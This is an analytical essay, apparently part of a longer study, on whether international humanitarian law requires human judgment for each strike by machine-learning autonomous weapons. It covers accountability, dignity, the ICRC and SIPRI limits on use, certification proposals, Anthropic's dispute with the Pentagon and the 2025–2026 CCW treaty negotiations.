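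Human approval is not enough unless the decision-maker has time to deliberate, suitable training, good information and personal accountability. Without these, Asaro says, a person approving targets from a screen may be "no better than an automaton". The hurried approvals reported for Lavender would fail this standard, even though a human made them.

Asaro supports the argument with a comparison to courts. He argues that due process includes the right to question a rule and how a court applies it, and to have a human consider the objection, so an automated judge would be unacceptable however accurate it was. The comparison is weaker on a battlefield, where an enemy soldier has no right to a hearing before an attack and the law often lets an attacker strike without warning.

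This position conflicts with the humanitarian argument for autonomy. If a machine did outperform people, Asaro would have it advise a person who then decides. That could preserve much of the benefit when there is time, but not when a missile is seconds from a ship. Asaro accepts that treaty negotiators might debate exemptions for missile defenses. The difficult case is when there is time, but people regularly overrule good advice and more civilians die as a result. Asaro's principle would still require a human to decide.

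Anderson and Waxman, the law professors who opposed a ban, thought the argument ended there, with a moral principle that people either accept or don't. Asaro answered that the principle is already implicit in the law. Additional Protocol I gives this some support, since it addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But a commander who chooses an area, a time and a type of target has also planned an attack, so the phrase does not show that someone must decide on every target. Asaro concludes that killing without human reason and judgment "should be illegal" and calls for a treaty to prohibit it, which suggests that existing law does not clearly do so.

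### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A war crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. In *Killer robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. Human Rights Watch later considered the possible answers and found that often nobody would be criminally liable. A machine has no state of mind, and punishing it would achieve nothing. A commander who launches it is directly responsible only if the launch was meant to commit a crime, such as killing civilians, rather than to destroy tanks.

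Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, under which superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles:

- The machine cannot form criminal intent, so no subordinate has committed a crime.
- The commander may have had no information that would give warning of the unlawful strike.
- Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
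- A commander who loses communications with the weapon may also lose the effective control that the doctrine requires.

Civil lawsuits would not help much. In the United States, the military is immune from suits over combat, and contractors are largely immune if they build what the government specified. A no-fault scheme could compensate victims, but it would not condemn or deter anyone.

The usual reply is that command responsibility and good records can provide the missing accountability. According to the *Reason* magazine article *Killer Robots*, the legal scholar Duncan Hollis argues that states and their representatives are supposed to answer for war crimes by their troops, and could answer in the same way for deploying robots that violate human rights. Peter Margulies, a law professor, makes a similar argument about commanders.

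The automatic logs that the United States points to would help with evidence. Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to blame each other, which would be harder with a record of the settings, warnings and camera images. Logs could also show what a commander knew. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistakes would put commanders on notice about other robots of the same type. Those mistakes should put them on notice if every munition carries a copy of the same frozen machine-learning model, because every copy has the same weaknesses. However, logs cannot prove criminal intent if nobody had it.

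The remaining case is a careful commander whose well-tested weapon unexpectedly misidentifies a bus as a tank and destroys it. No one has committed a war crime, but the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake of that kind. The gap is therefore not unique to machines, though investigators can ask a soldier what he thought he saw. Personal responsibility may be missing, but Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold the state responsible.

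The ICRC's position paper leaves accountability outside its scope, but its description of these weapons makes the gap look smaller. Human Rights Watch compares an autonomous weapon to a soldier making its own determinations, which makes command responsibility the relevant doctrine and raises all four obstacles. The ICRC insists that the decision to launch is always a human one and that users remain accountable for it. On that view the commander is someone using a weapon, and a court would ask whether activating it was lawful given what the commander knew.

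Campaigners see a role for record-keeping. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September talks in Geneva, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep draft provisions for a "responsible chain of command" and for traceable, explainable systems. But Stop Killer Robots says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is only meaningful if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

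Anderson and Waxman thought that prosecution is only one of many ways to enforce the law, and that insisting on it might block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey replied that without accountability more civilians would be in danger. Neither side had evidence about how armies behave when they use such weapons.

States have a legal duty to prosecute grave breaches of the law of war, but that duty does not make a weapon unlawful merely because some of its mistakes are not crimes. The accountability gap is therefore a better reason to make new law than to conclude that existing law already bans these weapons.

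### Dignity and public conscience

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) holds that human control is necessary for ethical as well as legal reasons. The main ethical argument is about dignity. Human Rights Watch says machines cannot understand or respect the value of a human life and reduce their targets to data points. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation" and adds that to a machine there is no difference between a "who" and a "what". *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous violence dehumanizes the people who use it as well as its targets, partly because killing becomes routine.

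An artillery shell can't respect the value of life either, so the dignity argument must be that no human decides to kill the particular person who dies. But gunners who shell an area often don't make that decision. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that several scholars have criticized opponents of autonomous weapons for relying on dignity. The argument is most persuasive against weapons that target people and has almost no force against those that shoot down missiles.

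Dignity also matters in human rights law. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) cites Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who argued that unmanned systems violate the right to dignity when police use them to apply force. It is harder to say whether the same right restricts attacks on enemy soldiers in war.

The Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties, connects the ethical arguments to IHL by referring to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* calls the clause a moral baseline for judging new technologies, and the organization's 2012 report said it prohibits weapons that offend public conscience. The ICRC more cautiously describes the clause as confirming that these principles continue to protect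 people, and does not base its legal argument on it.

### Which objections better weapons could meet

Human Rights Watch also expects armies to use autonomous weapons outside the settings where they might be lawful. It points to cluster munitions, which even generally responsible militaries used widely in populated areas, although defenders used to argue that forces could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, while the ICRC would allow some uses within strict limits.

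The table sorts the objections by whether a better weapon would answer them.

| Objection | Who makes it | Legal or ethical | Could better technology answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon strikes the wrong things too often | Sharkey, Human Rights Watch | Legal | Yes |
| Users cannot foresee what an opaque model will strike | ICRC | Legal | Yes, if models become predictable and explainable enough |
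| Users know learning systems and swarms only as probabilities | ICRC | Legal | Yes, if designers can constrain their behavior |
| Machines cannot read intentions and context | Human Rights Watch, Sharkey | Legal | In principle, though Sharkey doubts it |
| The law gives its duties to people | ICRC, Asaro | Legal, and for Asaro also ethical | No |
| Weighing lives against military advantage is a value judgment | Sharkey, Asaro | Both | No |
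| Nobody is personally accountable | Human Rights Watch, Sharkey | Both | No, though logs would supply evidence |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots, Asaro | Mainly ethical | No |
| The weapons offend humanity and public conscience | Human Rights Watch | Ethical standards in a legal clause | No |
| Armies will not keep to the permitted uses | Human Rights Watch | Neither; a prediction about states | No |

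A "no" in the last column doesn't mean the objection is correct. A state could accept that the law gives its duties to people and still hold that a commander fulfills them when activating the weapon.

The purely ethical objections do not bind a state until it agrees to a rule that reflects them, and agreement is some way off. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the November conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status unsettled. In August, Stop Killer Robots had warned in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that talks focused on legal compliance might neglect the wider importance of human control. The campaign wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate the weapons are.

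## The case for learned weapons only within narrow limits

Some people don't accept that testing is enough, but they don't accept that a person must judge every strike either. The ICRC and researchers close to it would limit a weapon's task until a commander can predict what the weapon will do. The roboticist Mary Cummings would instead let a weapon do anything it has been shown to do better than people. The AI company Anthropic says the technology may be good enough one day but isn't yet.

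### Shrinking the task

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account of the first approach in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. It draws on a 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Some thought better technology could eventually remove the legal difficulties, while others thought the law itself limits autonomy. Both groups agreed that users should at least control the weapon's settings and surroundings and be able to intervene. States could therefore adopt such limits without settling the legal argument, though the first group would expect to relax them as weapons improve.

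The limits reduce the number of outcomes a commander has to foresee, and each does so differently.

If a weapon is restricted to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, a target's status is unlikely to change before the strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a bus that carried soldiers but might have returned to civilian use by then. A commander who sends a weapon after tanks rarely has to foresee such a change. But the restriction covers only what the designers mean the weapon to attack, and a trained model may still mistake a tractor for a tank.

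Keeping the weapon away from civilians protects them from that kind of mistake. If there are no tractors in the area, nobody needs to know how often the model misidentifies them. This is probably the most valuable limit on a learned weapon, because it also protects civilians from errors that testers never thought to look for. It simplifies the proportionality assessment too, since there are no bystanders to count.

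A smaller search area means fewer encounters. Suppose that the 300 civilian trucks in the earlier example are spread evenly over a square ten kilometers on a side. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and errors that are independent of each other, there is a 95 percent chance that the model flags at least one truck. A search area one kilometer on a side would contain about three trucks, and the chance would fall to 3 percent. (Errors by a single model are often not independent, because trucks of the same make may all fool it.)

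A time limit keeps the commander's information from becoming too outdated. The longer the munition circles, the more likely it is that refugees have arrived or enemy soldiers have surrendered since anyone last checked.

Supervision and deactivation are meant to handle problems the other limits miss. A person watching the munition's video can call off its dive. An automatic fail-safe can make the munition return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. Designers can also load a map of schools and hospitals that it must not strike.

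Boulanin and colleagues found no single combination that suits every situation. Where one limit is weak, the others have to be tighter.

### The munition at sea, in the desert and in a town

If the makers retrained the loitering munition to recognize warships, the sea would suit the limits well. Warships are military objectives by nature, and a navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio. Ships are also slow. One traveling at 20 knots covers about 19 kilometers in half an hour, so if radar shows no civilian ship inside the search area or within 19 kilometers of it, none traveling at that speed can enter during a half-hour flight. But a fishing boat that ignores the warning is still protected, and so is a hospital ship. Boulanin and colleagues stress that users who control the surroundings still have a duty to distinguish.

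In open desert, the munition is again used against tanks. A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour can travel 30 kilometers during a half-hour flight, so the crew must either check a much wider margin or shorten the flight. A ten-minute flight needs a margin of only ten kilometers. The crew can't put up fences or warning signs on ground that the enemy holds, so it is harder to keep civilians away from an offensive weapon than from a fixed defensive one. An attack may be lawful here, but somebody should still watch the video for surrendering tank crews and burnt-out wrecks.

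A tank in a town is still a military objective by nature, but people live beside it and the attacker usually can't move them. The ICRC's proposed limits would rule out the autonomous mode there. Boulanin and colleagues are slightly less strict. They say users cannot rely on their planning assumptions where civilians are present, and would have to compensate with tight limits on area and time and with constant supervision.

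The crew could instead choose or approve every target, which would make the munition no longer autonomous. But Boulanin and colleagues say that if the crew rubber-stamp the machine's choices, the munition may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

### What a supervisor can do

Supervision is the least dependable of the limits. People pay less attention to a machine the more reliable they think it is. They also dismiss correct information from a machine known for false alarms. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of operators trusting their system too little.

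Even an operator with the right degree of trust may be unable to take over in time. The researchers say this problem led to two friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq in 2003. The commander in charge described the job afterward as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Training helps, as does giving operators something to do besides watch. More operators help too. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

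people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under the formula, one munition with one payload would need three people, and ten such munitions would need 21. An army that buys autonomous weapons to save on staff is unlikely to follow it.

The enemy can also jam the video link. If jamming is likely, a commander should set the other limits as though nobody will be watching, and rely on the fail-safe to end the flight.

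### The line that states might draw

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the negotiators in Geneva to add two of its proposed rules to their draft. The first would restrict targets to military objectives by nature, a limit that earlier drafts had included but the July version left out. The second would ban weapons that target people, including any that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. The ICRC doubts that anyone could realistically use such weapons in combat without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire them.

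The ICRC was willing to start treaty negotiations without either rule in the text. It appealed to states again in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) on November 18, during the review conference. Russia then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold, so neither rule is close to becoming law.

China also says that autonomous weapons must stay under human control, but it would prohibit far fewer of them. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Chinese working paper of 2022 treats a weapon as unacceptable only if it meets all five of these criteria:

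- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, with no possibility of human intervention.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that nobody controls.

The loitering munition has a frozen model and a link that lets the crew abort, so the ban would not cover it, whether it flew over a town or a desert. Any weapon with a working off switch would be exempt. The ban may not prohibit anything new, because IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. For the remaining systems, China would require "appropriate" human involvement, which in practice seems to mean supervising the system rather than approving each target. Gerald Mako points out in his Lieber Institute analysis that China is itself developing many of the weapons the ban would not cover.

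### Certifying performance

Cummings, who flew fighters for the US Navy before becoming a professor of robotics, thinks control is the wrong thing to demand. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings argued that "meaningful human control" could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away or watching it until impact, and that people under pressure make poor controllers. In 1994, for example, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators in one inquiry counted 130 human errors behind the incident.

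Cummings instead proposed "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. Senior decision-makers would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Developers would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages targets better than people do in similar circumstances. A weapon used against moving or unexpected targets would have to be significantly better than people. Cummings also wanted international standards, proof of strong safeguards against hacking, and an end to the rule that shields American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

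This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which names no benchmark. Most people can understand human performance as a benchmark, but it matters greatly which humans are being compared. A pilot with seconds to decide is much easier to outperform than a team that has planned a strike for weeks. A model that does better than people on average might still make mistakes that no person would. Cummings showed how an image classifier could misidentify a familiar vehicle in an unusual pose. Certifiers would need evidence about such rare failures, and Cummings admitted that engineers did not yet know how to test for them.

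The proposal's best example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which Cummings considers much more accurate than a pilot against fixed, well-mapped buildings. But people choose the building beforehand, so a Tomahawk used this way is not an autonomous weapon under the standard definition, and the ICRC's limits would not apply to it. Cummings concluded in 2019 that machine vision was deeply flawed and that people still had to identify moving targets. That conclusion needs checking against current systems.

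For now, certification and the ICRC's limits might well permit similar weapons, but that would change if the technology became good enough. Cummings argues that commanders would then be obliged to use the better weapon, presumably in towns as well, where the ICRC's limits would still prohibit it.

### Anthropic's "not yet"

Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that the Pentagon has used for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning. The company's contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's demand to drop those terms. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

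Amodei said such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and he did not oppose them in principle. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei also said that without proper oversight the weapons could not exercise the judgment of professional troops, and that they needed guardrails that did not yet exist.

This statement matters because it comes from a leading developer, which presumably knows the weaknesses of its models better than its customers do. But "frontier AI" refers to large general-purpose models like Claude, while the loitering munition uses an image classifier trained for a single task. Amodei's statement is little evidence of whether that classifier is reliable. He also did not name an error rate at which the answer would change.

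The dispute soon turned to who sets the limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Amodei had written that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, and that the department was free to choose other contractors. He objected to its threats to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to security, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards, which would treat Claude as essential to security.

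The Pentagon applied the label in March under two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

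These cases are about how the government treats its suppliers, and neither ruling decides whether a learned weapon can comply with IHL. They do show that a contractual limit is fragile, because it applies only to one company's models and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms.

### Limits in wartime, and what they cost

Critics who want a stronger ban doubt that limits would hold in wartime. Armies used to mark minefields with signs and fences to keep civilians out, but Boulanin and colleagues note that these measures proved ineffective. The ICRC warns that militaries are already loosening the constraints on where and against what they use autonomous weapons, and that this trend may be hard to reverse.

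Limits on a learned weapon may be even easier to drop than fences. Extending a flight from ten minutes to two hours could take only a change of settings, and adding trucks to the target profile only a software update. Militaries will probably drop supervision first, because a munition that can finish its attack without a link is most useful when the enemy is jamming. If a commander had promised to abort whenever the link failed, the enemy could stop an attack simply by jamming the link.

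The limits also do little to address the objection to machines killing people at all, since most tanks have a crew. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ethical duty to reason about every use of force would generally rule out autonomous weapons, except perhaps against targets such as incoming missiles.

The opposite complaint is that limits have drawbacks. Tanks parked between houses and enemy troops riding in borrowed civilian trucks would be safe from autonomous weapons, though not from other attacks, and an enemy who knew the rules could exploit them. The limits might also harm civilians. Cummings imagines a weapon that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts to a less harmful spot. It would do the most good in a town, but the ICRC would forbid its autonomous use there, and an army might fire artillery instead.

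Nobody has shown that a learned weapon would spare more civilians in towns than the alternatives, and outsiders can check whether an army keeps a munition out of towns much more easily than they can check its claim that the munition is safe among civilians. But the ICRC's proposed wording doesn't let a weapon qualify for an exception through testing. If tests ever do show that a learned weapon spares more civilians, states would have to amend the rule before they could use it in towns.

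## Whether the law requires a human to judge each strike

How much new law states need depends on what existing law requires. If a person must judge every strike, no machine-learning weapon may select its own targets, however well it performs. If people need only judge whether to switch the weapon on, engineers can do a great deal to help them judge well. The dispute centers on one article of Additional Protocol I and on when an "attack" begins.

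### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

Article 57 opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. It then requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive harm. Under a further clause, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

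"Those who" refers to people, and neither the United States nor the ICRC thinks a machine can hold these duties. But the phrase doesn't specify when people must plan or decide. Staff officers plan artillery barrages hours ahead, and gunners can't call back a shell. The rule on excessive harm also concerns the harm an attacker expects at launch. None of this suggests that somebody must make a new decision just before impact.

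Other wording in the law suggests that the judgment must be made at the time of the strike. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time, and a crew can hardly verify a target before it has been selected. The ICRC cites a study group of the International Law Association, which warned that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". But the ICRC makes a partial exception for tanks, warships and other military objectives by nature, so even it does not think that verification must always wait for an individual target.

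The clause on cancelling an attack is the hardest to reconcile with an autonomous weapon. It doesn't specify who must cancel, so perhaps an automatic fail-safe could do it. But the mistake must first become apparent to somebody, and a crew without a video link won't learn of it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a SIPRI study also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, report that some states and experts infer from this clause and the duty of constant care that people must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. Others reply that precautions need only be feasible.

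That reply seems right, since armies have long used shells that nobody can recall, but it doesn't excuse every choice of weapon. A crew that could have used a munition with a video link but chose one without it can hardly claim that supervision wasn't feasible.

### When an attack begins

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, even in defense, but doesn't specify when an attack starts or stops. That rarely matters when a soldier aims and fires a rifle, but a loitering munition may strike half an hour after launch.

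Suppose scouts report at 9:55 that a stretch of farmland holds enemy tanks and no civilians. The crew activates and launches the munition at 10:00, and it starts searching the farmland at 10:20. Refugees on tractors enter the area at 10:25. At 10:32 the model scores a tractor above the threshold, and the munition dives at it.

The SIPRI study offers two ways to determine when such an attack starts. Under the first, it starts when somebody comes into direct danger. That might be 10:32, when the model picks out the tractor, or 10:20, when the search begins and everything in the area is at risk. Under the second, it starts with the human act that sets it in motion, which would be the activation at 10:00. The study allows a possible exception for weapons that begin to search only when they reach a distant area, which would put the start at 10:20 again.

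What the crew had to do depends on when the attack began. If it began at 10:32, the rules on attacks took effect while no person was acting. Either nobody had a duty to apply them, which is absurd, or somebody should have been watching. If it began at 10:00, the crew could comply by relying on the scouts' report, as long as they allowed for foreseeable changes such as refugees on the road. They would still have to call off the dive if they learned about the tractors in time and had a way to stop it.

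Under the ICRC's rule, each strike is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so there is always a person to apply the law. If a ship's defensive gun is switched on for a month before it fires at a missile, the attack on that missile counts as having begun a month earlier, before the enemy launched it. If the gun fires at ten missiles, all ten attacks began at the same moment. This is artificial but harmless, because in effect it means that whoever switched on the gun must answer for all its strikes.

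The American view that activation may not be an attack describes the idle gun more naturally. The related American point, that one firing may be only part of an attack, also has support. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, and the same position appears in the American *Law of War Manual*. The ICRC replies that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Without such limits, a commander could justify almost any strike by pointing to the wider war. Additional Protocol I also forbids attackers to treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one, so they may not treat a town with five scattered tanks as one large target.

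The weakness of the American view is that the rule on attacks might not cover the only moment when a person decides anything. The United States avoids this in practice because, under its 2019 paper, the commander asks whether activating the weapon would pose an excessive risk to civilians. It thus applies the rule at activation, even though it doubts that activation is an attack. The two sides therefore disagree less about when people must judge than about how many strikes they may judge together and how sure they must be.

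### What landmines show

Both sides use landmines to support their arguments. The United States points out that soldiers can lawfully lay an anti-tank mine without intending to destroy any particular tank. The ICRC points to Amended Protocol II of 1996, a treaty on mines and booby traps, under which several rules on attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay a mine.

Both are correct, and together their points favor requiring human judgment at activation rather than at each strike. If IHL required a person to judge every strike, all anti-tank mines would be unlawful, yet the 1996 protocol regulates them instead of banning them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Nobody approves each of those strikes, and states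 that thought the law required such approval would hardly have written the exemption.

The 1996 protocol also counts against the claim that activation may not matter. It bans the indiscriminate use of mines, which it defines as any "placement" that breaks rules much like those on attacks, so soldiers have to make the legal judgment when they lay a mine, not when a vehicle reaches it. The United States is a party to the protocol, so it can't easily argue that the duty arises later for a similar weapon.

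The drafters wrote "indiscriminate use" where Additional Protocol I has "indiscriminate attacks". The SIPRI study suggests that they may have regarded the two as equivalent. Another possible inference is that they needed a separate rule because laying a mine is not an attack. Either way, the duty falls on the people who lay the mine.

A mine stays where soldiers put it, so they can fence off the area, while a loitering munition moves. A mine is also much easier to understand than a learned weapon. Soldiers know that any heavy vehicle, including a bus full of passengers, will set off a pressure-fused anti-tank mine. The mine therefore has a very high false-positive rate, but soldiers can still use it lawfully because they know this and can keep buses away. A learned model may make far fewer mistakes and still be harder to use lawfully, because its users know less about which buses it will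 mistake for tanks.

The history of mines also suggests that technical safeguards may not satisfy states forever. In 1907 states agreed that sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 1996 protocol added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could remain active. An overwhelming majority of states still found these safeguards inadequate for anti-personnel mines, and banned those mines the following year.

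### Three readings and what research could do under each

These arguments stem from a disagreement about the purpose of IHL. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether it regulates only the effects of attacks, in which case armies may use any mix of people and machines that avoids unlawful results, or whether it also requires people to do the evaluating. They find no general answer in IHL about how people and machines must share the work. At least three readings are possible, and technical research could achieve something different under each.

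If the law requires a person to judge each strike, somebody must look at the vehicle on the screen and decide before the munition dives. Researchers could give that person a sharper picture, a link that resists jamming, or software that points out raised hands or a red cross. But they could not make it lawful to leave the decision to the munition, even if the munition made no mistakes in a million trials.

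This reading is hard to reconcile with the use of mines and of guns that protect ships from missiles. Nobody can judge each missile in time, and the guns' fire counts as an attack because the legal definition covers defense as well as offense. Supporters could answer that the law requires judgment about each strike only where it is feasible. A crew with a working video link would then have to judge each dive, but a crew facing heavy jamming might not.

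If the law instead requires people to judge when they activate the weapon, and their judgment must cover every strike they can reasonably foresee, then what they know about the weapon determines how they can lawfully use it. Research that makes its behavior easier to foresee would therefore expand its lawful uses. Testing it in fields full of tractors would help, as would software that breaks off an attack when the scene looks unfamiliar.

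The law is less clear about how sure users must be. The ICRC says they must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Taken literally, this standard would rule out every learned weapon near civilians, because its model always has some chance of error. The ICRC softens the standard by asking users to account for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable. In the earlier example of a small search area, the model had a 3 percent chance of flagging a civilian truck. The ICRC might well call that mistake foreseeable and the attack unlawful, while the United States would count the possible mistake in the proportionality assessment. Researchers might reduce the chance to 0.3 percent, but experiments can't show what chance of error the law accepts.

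On the loosest reading, the judgment is shared by everyone who shapes the weapon and its use, from the engineers who choose the training pictures to the commander who sets the time limit. The SIPRI study describes a related split in the Geneva talks. Some hold that a single commander must answer for the decision, because a commander is best placed to assess the context, while others hold that responsibility may lie with many people in the chain of command. Critics say that sharing responsibility leaves no one fully responsible. Defenders answer that armies already make decisions this way, and that it works as long as everyone knows who decides what and investigators can trace the decisions afterward.

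Research would matter most under this reading, because design choices would be part of the legal judgment. An engineer who raised the confidence threshold to spare more trucks would be taking a precaution on the army's behalf. But an engineer who labeled pictures two years ago did not plan or decide upon today's attack, and can't know who lives beside the road. Engineers' judgments help only if the commander learns of them, for example through a warning that nobody has tested the model on tractors.

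The view that the law requires human judgment when a weapon is activated fits Article 57, the mine protocol and the cluster-munition exemption better than the alternatives. If that view is right, the law does not generally require a human to judge each strike, but the people who activate a weapon must know enough about its likely strikes to judge them, and must intervene later where feasible.

### What states have agreed since 2019

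States might have agreed on a stricter reading since they wrote those treaties. They discuss the matter in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

The group's reports can be evidence of existing law, even though they are not treaties. They may show that states believe the law already requires them to do something, and customary law consists of that belief together with what states actually do. They may also record an agreement among a treaty's parties about what the treaty means, which courts take into account when they interpret it. A list of proposals for a future treaty does neither unless states present it as a statement of existing law.

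By this measure, the group's 2019 report is good evidence. It affirmed that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. The United States and Russia both joined the consensus, and the sentence concerns the law as it stood. But the sentence doesn't specify who must judge, when, or what they must judge, so it is compatible with all three readings.

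The group's eleven guiding principles, adopted the same year, leave a similar gap. Under one of them, people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The SIPRI study observes that this principle concerns human responsibility, not human agency. It therefore leaves open whether the person who answers for a strike, or any person, must decide on it.

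Later statements drew more supporters but were not much more precise. In 2022, 70 states told a UN General Assembly committee that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" to ensure compliance with IHL. In 2023, the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states said in September 2025 that the resulting draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 held that view a year later.

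A government can want a treaty without believing that its rules are already law. Some of these governments may think the law has a gap, while others may want a treaty to spell out duties they already accept. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law.

The GGE on LAWS came closest to an answer in its draft of December 2025. The *Rolling text* (2025) said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. It would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also said that states "should" limit the types of targets and the time, area and number of engagements, prevent weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, and have a human assess legal obligations.

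The draft did not require a person to judge each strike. It said states should ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or deactivate itself, so a munition with a self-destruct timer and no video link would have satisfied that measure. The measure is close to judgment at activation. The draft also called for human judgment and control across a weapon's life cycle, which adds an element of shared judgment. The draft is weak evidence of law because its opening lines call the consensus provisional and state that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

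### "Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable"

The December draft contained none of these four words. Its nearest equivalent was the requirement that users can anticipate a weapon's effects. By the final round of talks, which ended in early September 2026, the draft contained such requirements, including the ones on traceable and explainable systems that Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep.

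The SIPRI study concluded in 2021 that compliance with existing law depends on three abilities: to foresee a weapon's effects, to limit them as the law requires, and to trace them to the people responsible. Predictability and reliability help people foresee and limit effects, and traceability helps them identify who was responsible. Explainability has the weakest connection to existing law, because a crew may know from tests what a model will do without knowing why.

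American and Russian diplomats took about fifteen hours to make the cuts on the last day. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's account of the Washington Post's reporting, lists the deletions as "predictable", "reliable", the requirement that people verify targets identified by AI, and a clause obliging users to consider ethics. The list doesn't include "traceable" or "explainable", but it may be incomplete. The session was closed, with the cameras off, and civil-society observers had to leave, according to Tan. Washington and Moscow each had about ten lawyers there, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

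The verification clause would have come close to requiring human judgment about each strike. Its removal shows that states have not agreed on such a rule, but it does not show that existing law lacks one, because a government may oppose a clause as bad policy or prefer not to sign it.

Tan notes that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble the deleted ones, which suggests that the United States may object mainly to an international commitment. But the directive doesn't help establish customary law, because an army that tests its weapons to comply with its own policy isn't showing that it believes international law requires the tests.

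Removing "predictable" may also change less than it appears to. If the law requires judgment at activation, users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, because they could not otherwise verify targets or estimate civilian harm. This would be true whether or not a new instrument states the requirement.

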